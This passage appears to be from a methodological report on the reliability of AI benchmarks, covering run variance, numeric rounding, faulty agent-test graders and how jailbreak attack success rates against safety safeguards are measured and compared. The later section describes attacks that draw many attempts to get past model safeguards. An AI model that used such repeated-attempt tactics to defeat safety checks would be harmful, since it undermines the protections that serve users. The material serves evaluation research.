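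*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) has the largest set of repeated runs, with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. At that level, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 4 points between two agents run once each, and the leaders on the benchmark are often closer than that.

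Repeats can also reverse a close result. *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for chip-design code, ran three Anthropic models three times each on 60 tasks. Two of the models swapped order compared with an earlier study, and their score ranges overlapped. The paper still calls the lead "real but not decisive", which seems too strong given this evidence. It recommends at least three runs for every leaderboard entry.

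Evaluators can repeat the generation of answers, the grading, or both. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), where models build web applications and an AI agent tests them, measured the variance from each step separately for three models. Each model built six applications five times, and the agent then graded one fixed set of applications five times. Generation accounted for 92.5% of the variance for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Regrading the same applications would therefore have missed most of the variance.

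### Rounding inside the computer

At temperature zero, a model always takes the most probable token, so in theory it should write the same text every time. It often doesn't, because computers round the numbers in their calculations, and the effect of this rounding depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds the small numbers to 1 one at a time, each result rounds back to 1. The 32-bit format FP32 has much finer steps and gives the same total in both orders.

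A model adds up long lists of numbers to calculate the probability of each token. Graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums into parts, and the order of the additions can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the number of requests they process together (the batch size). Because GPUs round the results as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. The differences are usually too small to matter. But in one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, then gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". Every later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the two answers could then be very different.

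To measure the effect on scores, the researchers ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Here are the standard deviations of accuracy across those combinations, in percentage points. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with finer steps than BF16 but a smaller range.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 |
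|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a small rounding difference has many chances to change a token. Their two most likely next tokens also often have nearly equal probabilities. On MATH500, which has 500 problems instead of 30, the changes mostly cancelled out.

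Rounding alone moved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME 2024 score about as much as changing the seed did. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the model with ten seeds at a normal temperature and found a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Setting the temperature to zero therefore did not make the score more reproducible on other hardware.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, September 2026) compared the two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on identical hardware. Between 49% and 100% of replies differed, depending on the model and test. TinyLlama-1.1B's replies differed on 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the two most likely tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts diverged.

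Different wording often doesn't change the score. On a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2% of problems, but its programs had the same outcome on 97.6%. More of its results changed in mathematics. Out of 100 problems, it solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19 results changed while its accuracy went from 27% to 28%. The two scores were this close partly by luck, since 19 changes in random directions would typically move the score by √19, or about 4 points. Only 2% of results changed for Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems.

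The effect of rounding on a score is easy to overlook because it can be the same in every run. When Du, Khan and colleagues reran a model in one number format on one machine, with fixed settings, every token was the same. Ten such runs would have a standard deviation of zero, and an evaluator might conclude that the score was exact, although another format would have changed many of the answers. Sampling at a normal temperature and averaging many runs avoids this false precision, and Yuan and colleagues recommend it when resources allow. For a single run at temperature zero, they recommend FP32. Because FP32 needs more memory, they also offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

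### More runs or more items

Repeated runs can't remove the luck in the choice of items, as Keller and colleagues pointed out. How much they do help depends on the variance of a right-or-wrong result, which splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of p_i between items + average of p_i(1 − p_i) within items

Here p is the average of the success rates p_i. With N items and R runs of each, the standard error for similar items in general is

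√((between + within/R)/N)

while for the benchmark's own items it is √(within/(N × R)). Suppose a model solves half of all items 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance is 0.16 between items and 0.09 within them, which gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| Test | Attempts | For these items | For similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 run | 100 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
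| 100 items, 10 runs | 1,000 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 items, 1 run | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The last two tests cost about the same to run, but the one with more items gives a much more precise estimate of how a model would score on similar items. Even an infinite number of runs of the 100-item test would leave an error of 4.0 points.

In real data, the share of variance between items can be even larger. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analysed models that attempted 99 programming problems five times each. For the median model, 74.4% of the variance was between problems. Repeating those problems endlessly would therefore reduce the variance of its score by as much as adding 34% more problems and running each once. Treating all 495 attempts as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for similar problems in general, and about twice as wide as it should have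 been for those 99 problems.

Repeating runs helps more when comparing two models on the same items than when measuring one model's score, because some of the variance between items cancels out in the comparison. If two models had the same success rate on every item, any gap between them would come from random variation between runs, and enough repeats would bring it close to zero.

Repeated runs on one test can't show whether a gain carries over to another. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reinforcement learning. It averaged 30.7% over ten runs on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for the model it started from. Counting only variation between runs, the standard error of that gap is 1.6 points. But on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, LIMR scored 7.8% and its starting model 8.7%. The researchers see this pattern as a sign that the training had fitted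 the models too closely to the older test. Alternatively, the extra training may have happened to help with the kinds of problem in the 2024 test. A hundred more runs on AIME 2024 would have made the ten-point gain look more secure without revealing either possibility.

### Requiring every answer to be right

An evaluator can make consistency part of the score instead of averaging away the differences between runs. Humanity's First Exam, Google's test of easy questions, does this with 544 prompts in 136 families of four variants. On this test, Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% for consistency.

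A model passes a family only if it gives 16 correct answers, four to each of four prompts, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). A rule with only four tries per family could not have produced the reported failure rates. Under such a rule, a model that is right on 96% of tries would fail at most 16% of families, or 18% if the 96% was rounded up from 95.5%, but one of the five leaders failed 19.5%.

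The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would pass 0.978^16, or about 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. An error rate of 2.2% gives an average of 0.35 wrong answers per family of 16. All of them fall in the 7.6% of families that Astra failed, so a failed family contains between four and five wrong answers on average. The errors seem to come from a small number of prompts that Astra usually gets wrong, more than from occasional slips.

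Kelly and colleagues define the "Family Reliability Gap" as the difference between succeeding at least once in a family and succeeding every time. It combines two kinds of failure, since one model may lack the ability to do one of four variations, while another may be able to do all four but sometimes fails. The paper also defines consistency on repeated attempts at a single prompt, which can help to tell these cases apart.

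The larger shortfall would be an artifact if someone used it to show that models know less than their single-try scores suggest. The same applies to the wider gaps between models: the five leaders are about 2 points apart on single tries and 12 points apart on consistency. But the consistency score also depends on how errors are spread across families, which the single-try score doesn't measure. A model with 2.2% of answers wrong could pass anywhere from 65% of families, if no two errors fell in the same family of 16, to 97.8%, if its errors filled whole families. Someone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised needs to know where it falls in that range.

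The consistency score is also less precise than it would be with 544 independent prompts, because models tend to pass or fail related prompts together. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that the published intervals allow for this by resampling whole families of related prompts. With 136 families, the standard error is roughly 2 points for Astra's 92.4% and 3 points for Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5%. Astra's 12-point lead over Carbon is too large to be due to which families are in the test, but a gap of 3 or 4 points could be.

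More runs would not correct for how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions. Two of those five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, selecting questions this way could have made the test slightly easier for OpenAI's models, which took the top two places on single tries.

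Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which can be compared with Astra's 97.8% but not with its 92.4%. A person who got 90.8% of answers right, with independent errors, would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time.

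## Audits of published leaderboards and agent tests

Many widely quoted scores now come from tests of agents, which work in steps and produce a changed database, a computer program or a set of results instead of a letter or a number. Code has to determine whether that outcome is right, and it can fail in ways that the published score doesn't reveal. Since 2025, benchmark owners and outside researchers have rechecked several of these tests. They found graders that rejected correct work and others that passed agents which had done nothing. In one case, the grader had never run on about half of an agent's attempts.

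### Two separate jumps on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can use a scientific paper's code and data to reproduce its results. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton, uses the hardest level of this test, which had 45 tasks. In late 2025 it listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 42%, and about a week later the same model's score was 95%.

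In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), the HAL team explained why Opus 4.5's score increased. The score rose to 78% when Nicholas Carlini ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, instead of the team's CORE-Agent. Correcting the grading then raised it to 95%.

The jump to 78% isn't a scoring artifact. The model produced different work in the new scaffold, and the same grader passed 35 tasks instead of 19. But the scaffold also decides which model looks best:

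| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first of the four models with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. Each figure comes from one run, so Opus 4.1's drop of four tasks could be luck, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is too large to be luck. The HAL team is unsure of the reason. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back more capable models.

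The jump from 78% to 95% is an artifact. The benchmark's builders knew that results can vary slightly between runs, so they ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard formula is

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

or about m ± 5s. If the runs give 0.87, 0.88 and 0.89, then s is 0.01 and the grader accepts anything from 0.83 to 0.93. If all three give exactly 0.8812, then s is zero and the accepted range has no width. An agent whose computer returned 0.8812000001 would fail. The grader was therefore strictest where the results were easiest to reproduce.

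Some other tasks had vague instructions, and the grader accepted only one of several valid readings. Together these faults affected eight tasks. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to those tasks by hand and accepted all of them. It also removed a ninth task because the paper's data was no longer online. Opus 4.5's final score was 42 of 44 tasks. Removing the ninth task accounts for less than two percentage points of the increase, since 35 of 44 is 79.5%.

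The effect of the scaffold is also harder to measure because CORE-Agent's 42% still comes from the faulty grader. If the grader wrongly failed none of the eight tasks in that run, the corrected score would be 19 of 44, or 43%. If it wrongly failed all eight, the score would be 27 of 44, or 61%. The gain from Claude Code on the corrected test is therefore between 34 and 52 points.

HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually corrected score, 95.5%, only for the top entry. Sonnet 4.5's 62.2% is an automatic score, so it should be compared with the top entry's automatic score of 77.8%.

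### Why better models expose grading faults

When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and nobody noticed these faults. A grader that rejects correct answers does no harm until a model gives correct answers. Suppose that a share f of the tasks have a fault of this kind, and that a model truly solves a share p of all tasks, whether or not they are faulty. Then

recorded score = p(1 − f)

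unfair failures = pf

The table uses f = 16%, close to the share of Opus 4.5's tasks that the CORE-Bench grader had wrongly failed.

| Tasks truly solved | Recorded score | Points lost unfairly | Unfair share of all recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.8% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 50% | 42.0% | 8.0 | 14% |
| 80% | 67.2% | 12.8 | 39% |
| 95% | 79.8% | 15.2 | 75% |
| 100% | 84.0% | 16.0 | 100% |

A weak model's recorded failures are mostly real mistakes, while a strong model's are mostly grading errors. Only two of the ten failures that the old grader recorded for Opus 4.5 were real. Strong models also find correct methods that the test's builders didn't think of, as Opus 4.5 often did, so f itself can grow as models improve.

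In the last row of the table, a perfect model scores only 84%, so progress seems to stop as models approach this false ceiling. OpenAI suspected a similar problem with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

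In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. One task required a program to read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, which the task description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't requested. One such task described a single bug, but its tests covered three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed the tests.

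Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every problem as described but never guessed a hidden requirement would score at most about 84%. A model can exceed this limit if its training data included the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the required parameter. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month improvement in the best score. A gap between two models near such a limit may reflect only which of them had more of the solutions in its training data. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

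Published scores on SWE-bench Verified cover different sets of tasks, because some tasks fail to run on some computers and developers leave them out. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. A model that passed 360 tasks and would have failed all the omitted ones would score 75.5% out of 477, 73.6% out of 489 and 72.0% out of 500. Leaving out 23 tasks would therefore raise its score by 3.5 points.

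### A large correction with little effect on the order

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult, original mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is at research level. On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a second version. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the following counts:

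| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch therefore changed or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. Models scored much higher on the new version, but their ranking stayed similar.

The formula above explains how both can be true. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a notice from May 2026, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Not every error makes a problem impossible to get right, but if all of these did, f would be 1/3. A model that truly solves 60% of the problems would then score 40%, and one that truly solves 45% would score 30%. Correcting the errors would raise the first score by 20 points and the second by 15, so the gap would grow from 10 points to 15 and the order would stay the same.

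A wrong reference answer lowers the score of every model that solves the problem by the same amount. The extraction fault that Hugging Face fixed with Math-Verify mainly lowered the scores of certain model families, so fixing it changed the order of the top 20.

Correcting a benchmark can change what people believe about the models even when the ranking stays the same. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI estimated how many problems were too hard for the models of the time. It set aside 10% of the benchmark for errors, which it considered a cautious allowance, and concluded that another 20% was probably out of reach. Epoch later had to correct or remove four times as many problems as it had allowed for, so some of the problems that had looked too hard probably contained errors.

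### Credit for doing nothing

A grader can also be too lenient. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for such faults in ten popular agent tests. Their best-known example is the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The grader, described in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also leaves it in the correct state.

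Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35%. The 38% is like the chance level in a multiple-choice test, but few readers would know to subtract it. An agent that tries to help and makes mistakes can also score lower than one that gives up, which reverses their ranking.

Other tests had checks that were too weak. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, and compares the code's output with that of a reference program on random inputs. Poorly chosen inputs added 31 percentage points to the share of programs it counted as correct. For example, a function might return zero for every negative number and leave positive numbers unchanged.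 If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

Lenient faults matter less as models improve, because only an incorrect attempt can pass by mistake. Together, strict and lenient faults shrink the gaps between models, as the errors of Schultzberg's AI judge did. If a grader fails 16% of correct attempts and passes 10% of incorrect ones, two models that truly solve 40% and 90% of the tasks score about 40% and 77%. The weaker model's mistaken passes and failures nearly cancel out, while the stronger model loses 13 points.

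That calculation assumes every model has the same error rates, but real error rates can differ between models. Earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues found that the tests for 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks let incorrect fixes pass, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

### Episodes that the grader skipped

HAL runs the airline part of τ-bench with two main scaffolds. Its developers wrote Tool-Calling for this benchmark, while the Generalist is meant for many different tests. Nine models ran with both, and the Generalist trailed by 13 points on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution looks up or changes something in the database. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced this gap to the grader, though a reader could easily take it as evidence that a general-purpose agent is worse at specialized work.

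τ-bench grades an episode, which is one attempt at one task, only when the episode formally ends. This happens if the agent uses a tool that closes the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer answers with a stop signal. The Generalist usually did its work, sent the customer a closing message and quit. The customer never replied, so the episode never ended, the grader never looked at the database, and HAL stored the attempt as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. A perfect agent that closed half its episodes in this way would have scored 50%.

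HAL publishes its records, so Liu could repeat each agent's stored actions in a copy of the airline system and grade the skipped episodes by the benchmark's own rule, without running any model again. Over all its runs, the Generalist rose from 30% to 43%. Tool-Calling hardly moved, and the 13-point gap over the nine shared models became a tie. Here are five of the nine:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
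|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |

The two scaffolds tie only on average. The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, mostly by three points or less, but leads by about ten points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each figure for the Generalist is based on only 40 to 82 episodes, so the small gaps mean little. The 27 separate runs of the two scaffolds form 351 pairs, and grading every episode reversed the order of 48 of them, or about one in seven.

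The lenient rule affects this result too. Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks where the right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that did nothing would also have gained. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%. In those tasks, 23 skipped episodes now passed, and Liu found the required change among the agent's own actions in all of them, so the agent had solved them. The correction shows that the two scaffolds score about the same when the benchmark grades both, but it does not show that they are equally good at the job.

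Liu's regrading relied on HAL's records of the agent's actions, and these also contained errors. To work out the correct final state, the grader runs the reference solution in the same simulated system, and the system added those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the list showed a complete correct solution. For tasks with at least two steps, repeating the stored actions gave the original mark only 70% of the time, compared with 92% after Liu removed the grader's steps. Re-scoring stored outputs is a good test of a scoring rule only if the records show exactly what the model did.

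HAL's cost figures had a similar fault. In 70 of 134 runs, the software counted every call to the model twice because two of its layers each logged the call. One run that cost $74.99 appears on the leaderboard at $149.98. The costs of 46 other runs were correct, so the fault changed which agents looked like good value.

### When the grader changes version

When benchmark owners fix their graders, old scores stay on the leaderboard beside new ones. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has a command that regrades saved attempts under the current rules and is meant to keep old and new results comparable. Liu ran the command on three sets of public files.

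For the banking tasks, the developers had announced the grading change and warned that scores from before and after it were not comparable. In the files that Liu regraded, the new grader changed some failures to passes but no passes to failures. It still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among the 17 entries, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place under the old grader to a tie for fifth. The new ranking is probably better.

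The change to the airline tasks got less attention. A new release changed the marking criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks and listed the fixes without warning that new scores might not be comparable with old ones. When Liu regraded four older files, 77 of 800 results changed, in both directions. Score changes ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

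On the telecom tasks, the command itself was faulty. It identifies files from "solo" runs by checking for one particular agent name, and four files used a slightly different name. For those files, the command rebuilt the simulated system without the customer's tools, so every saved step that used one of those tools failed. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The command printed warnings about individual steps but reported no error and still gave a score. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms the cause. The files were in the project's repository, and there is no sign that anyone published the false scores.

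Liu reported the three HAL faults on September 3, 2026. On October 7, the maintainers replied that they had reproduced all three. By then they had also added notes to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers can't compare directly with Tool-Calling's, but the scores and downloadable records are unchanged. By November 3, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval.

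### How common such faults are

Case reports can't show how common these faults are, because audits look where something already seems wrong. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model kept failing, so its figure of 59.4% applies only to those, and the other 362 could contain any number of faults. An audit of failures also misses incorrect solutions that passed, so its corrections can only raise scores. Zhu and colleagues found flaws in how seven of their ten benchmarks judged success, but they had chosen the ten for popularity and range. Liu expects similar faults on other leaderboards because they are built in similar ways, but acknowledges that this is an argument from mechanism and not a survey.

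Reviewing a whole benchmark removes the need to choose which tasks to check, but the result still depends on what the reviewer counts as a fault. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another reviewer's study of the full set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

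A benchmark's published error rate can be too low if reviewers miss errors, even when they check a random sample. Before the 2026 revision, Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random selection of FrontierMath problems a second time, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. The later AI-assisted review led to changes in 42% of problems. Because the earlier sample was random, its error rate must have been low mostly because the mathematicians missed errors.

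AI may make broad surveys practical. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that inspects benchmarks task by task for hidden requirements and weak grading. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a continuing audit of benchmark quality, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Such audits also need checking. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows, through its own audit, that software details that don't appear in the reported numbers can create a false conclusion. Liu's first count, published in September, missed 73 episodes that HAL had graded, because Liu searched for the grader's steps only at the end of each record.

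Even a reliable count of faulty tasks wouldn't show how many published gaps between models are false. The ranking on FrontierMath stayed similar after Epoch AI changed or removed 42% of the problems. HAL's 13-point gap disappeared although no tasks or marking rules had changed.

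## Safety tests and the cutoffs that turn scores into verdicts

Safety tests rely even more on judges and cutoffs than capability tests do. A program can check the database after an agent changes a flight booking, but someone has to decide whether a reply to a dangerous request is harmful. Developers use safety test results to decide which models to release and with what safeguards.

### From a reply to a rate

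A typical safety test sends a model a list of harmful requests, often altered to get past the model's safeguards. Researchers call such an attempt an attack or a jailbreak. A judge, either a person or a program, then marks each reply as harmful or harmless. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a reply marked harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the usual list size at only 100 to 500 requests, and they calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

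Marking a single reply already involves a cutoff. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used an AI judge with a published rubric called StrongREJECT. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is from 1 to 5. The combined score is

(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

and the reply counts as harmful if this is above 0.5. Two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, so the reply is harmless. A 3 and a 4 give 0.625, so it is harmful.

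A much cruder judge, keyword matching, searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues applied both judges to eight kinds of attack, testing each with 50 requests to each of three models, for 150 cases per attack. For one kind, keyword matching counted 144 successes (96.0%) and the rubric judge counted four (2.7%), so that attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the rubric. The researchers read the 50 replies that a scoring program had selected from one of the models and found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing or helping.

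The 96.0% is a scoring artifact if it is read as how often the models gave dangerous help. The 2.7% could also be wrong, because nobody had checked that judge against independent labels in this setting.

Errors can come from the requests as well as from the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, which had reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category of political activities. Of the ten requests in that category, they found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model can therefore score badly on such a list by answering ordinary questions.

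### Successes over different numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people can compare two attack success rates only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. That comparison would be unfair however large the sample was.

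Similarly, one study reported a rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one against the same model. The established method got one reply per request, while the new one got 392, and a program picked the most promising of them for the judge. By the any-of-k formula, a request that draws a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 attempts. The number of attempts could therefore account for the whole 58-point gap, but the two published rates aren't enough to tell whether it does.

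In new experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under most model settings, while the any-of-49 rate varied widely between the same settings. They also collected 50 replies to each of a set of unmodified requests from one model, and 83% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, which also allowed about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the best method against that model and less than 60% for most. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the 5-point difference means little, but a method that does no better than repeating the unmodified request has not been shown to add anything.

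Nguyen and colleagues produced a reversal by changing the rules for two methods, here called A and B, against one model:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 32%, one reply per request | 64%, five searches of up to five rounds |
| Revised rules | 66%, five replies per request | 16%, one search of up to five rounds |

Method B goes from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The researchers ran each version once and don't claim statistical significance. Still, a fall from 32 successes to 8 on the same 50 requests is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is more than five standard errors even if we treat the two results as separate samples. We can't tell how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts, because the revised rules also changed how method B arranged them.

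The right row to use depends on how many attempts a user can make. If a service suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, its owner needs the rate for a few attempts. The owner of a model that anyone can download and run in private should look at the rate for a great many.

Small software choices can also change the results. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack method against one model with several reasonable settings, such as different prompt templates and number formats, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

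### A judge that errs more on one model

Two models can face the same requests and the same number of attempts and still get an unfair comparison. Let the hit rate be the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate the share of harmless replies that it flags. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

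Take two models that both give harmful replies 10% of the time, and a judge that misses none of them. Its false-alarm rate is 5% for model A and 15% for model B, perhaps because model B likes to explain at length why a request is dangerous. The measured rates are

- model A: 100% × 10% + 5% × 90% = 14.5%
- model B: 100% × 10% + 15% × 90% = 23.5%

The models are equally safe, but their test scores differ by 9 points. If a customer rejects any model that scores above 20%, model A passes and model B fails. Testing with more requests would only make the false gap look more certain, as with Schultzberg's biased judge.

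A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make them look different when they are equally harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models give harmful replies 50% of the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the measured rates of harm are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The judge makes the same number of mistakes on each model, but they are mostly misses on the first and mostly false alarms on the second.

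Real judges show such differences. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.3 million replies and found biases of up to 24% that depended on the model and up to 25% that depended on the attack. The four models in their main comparison all derive from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so even closely related models can write differently enough to affect a judge's verdicts. Finding out which judge is wrong when two disagree requires human labels.

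One published comparison had them. A 2024 study by Guan and others tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests and reported how often each model responded safely. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated results from a graph and compared them with the human check in the study's appendix:

| Judge | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
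| Automated | 87.5% | 78.9% | 8.6 points | 0.004 |
| Human | 92% | 90% | 2 points | 0.38 |

The human check raised Claude's score by 11 points and o1's by less than 5, removing about three quarters of the gap. The p-values are based on treating the two sets of replies as separate samples, so a paired test might have detected a smaller difference. Beyer and colleagues accept the study's wider conclusions because the study also used larger private datasets.

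### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If an evaluator knows both error rates for a model, the equation above can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate)/(hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For model B, this gives (23.5 − 15)/(100 − 15), or 10%. When the hit rate is 100%, the formula matches the correction for guessing on multiple-choice questions, with false alarms in place of lucky guesses. The evaluator needs human labels for each model, including for replies that the judge marked as harmless.

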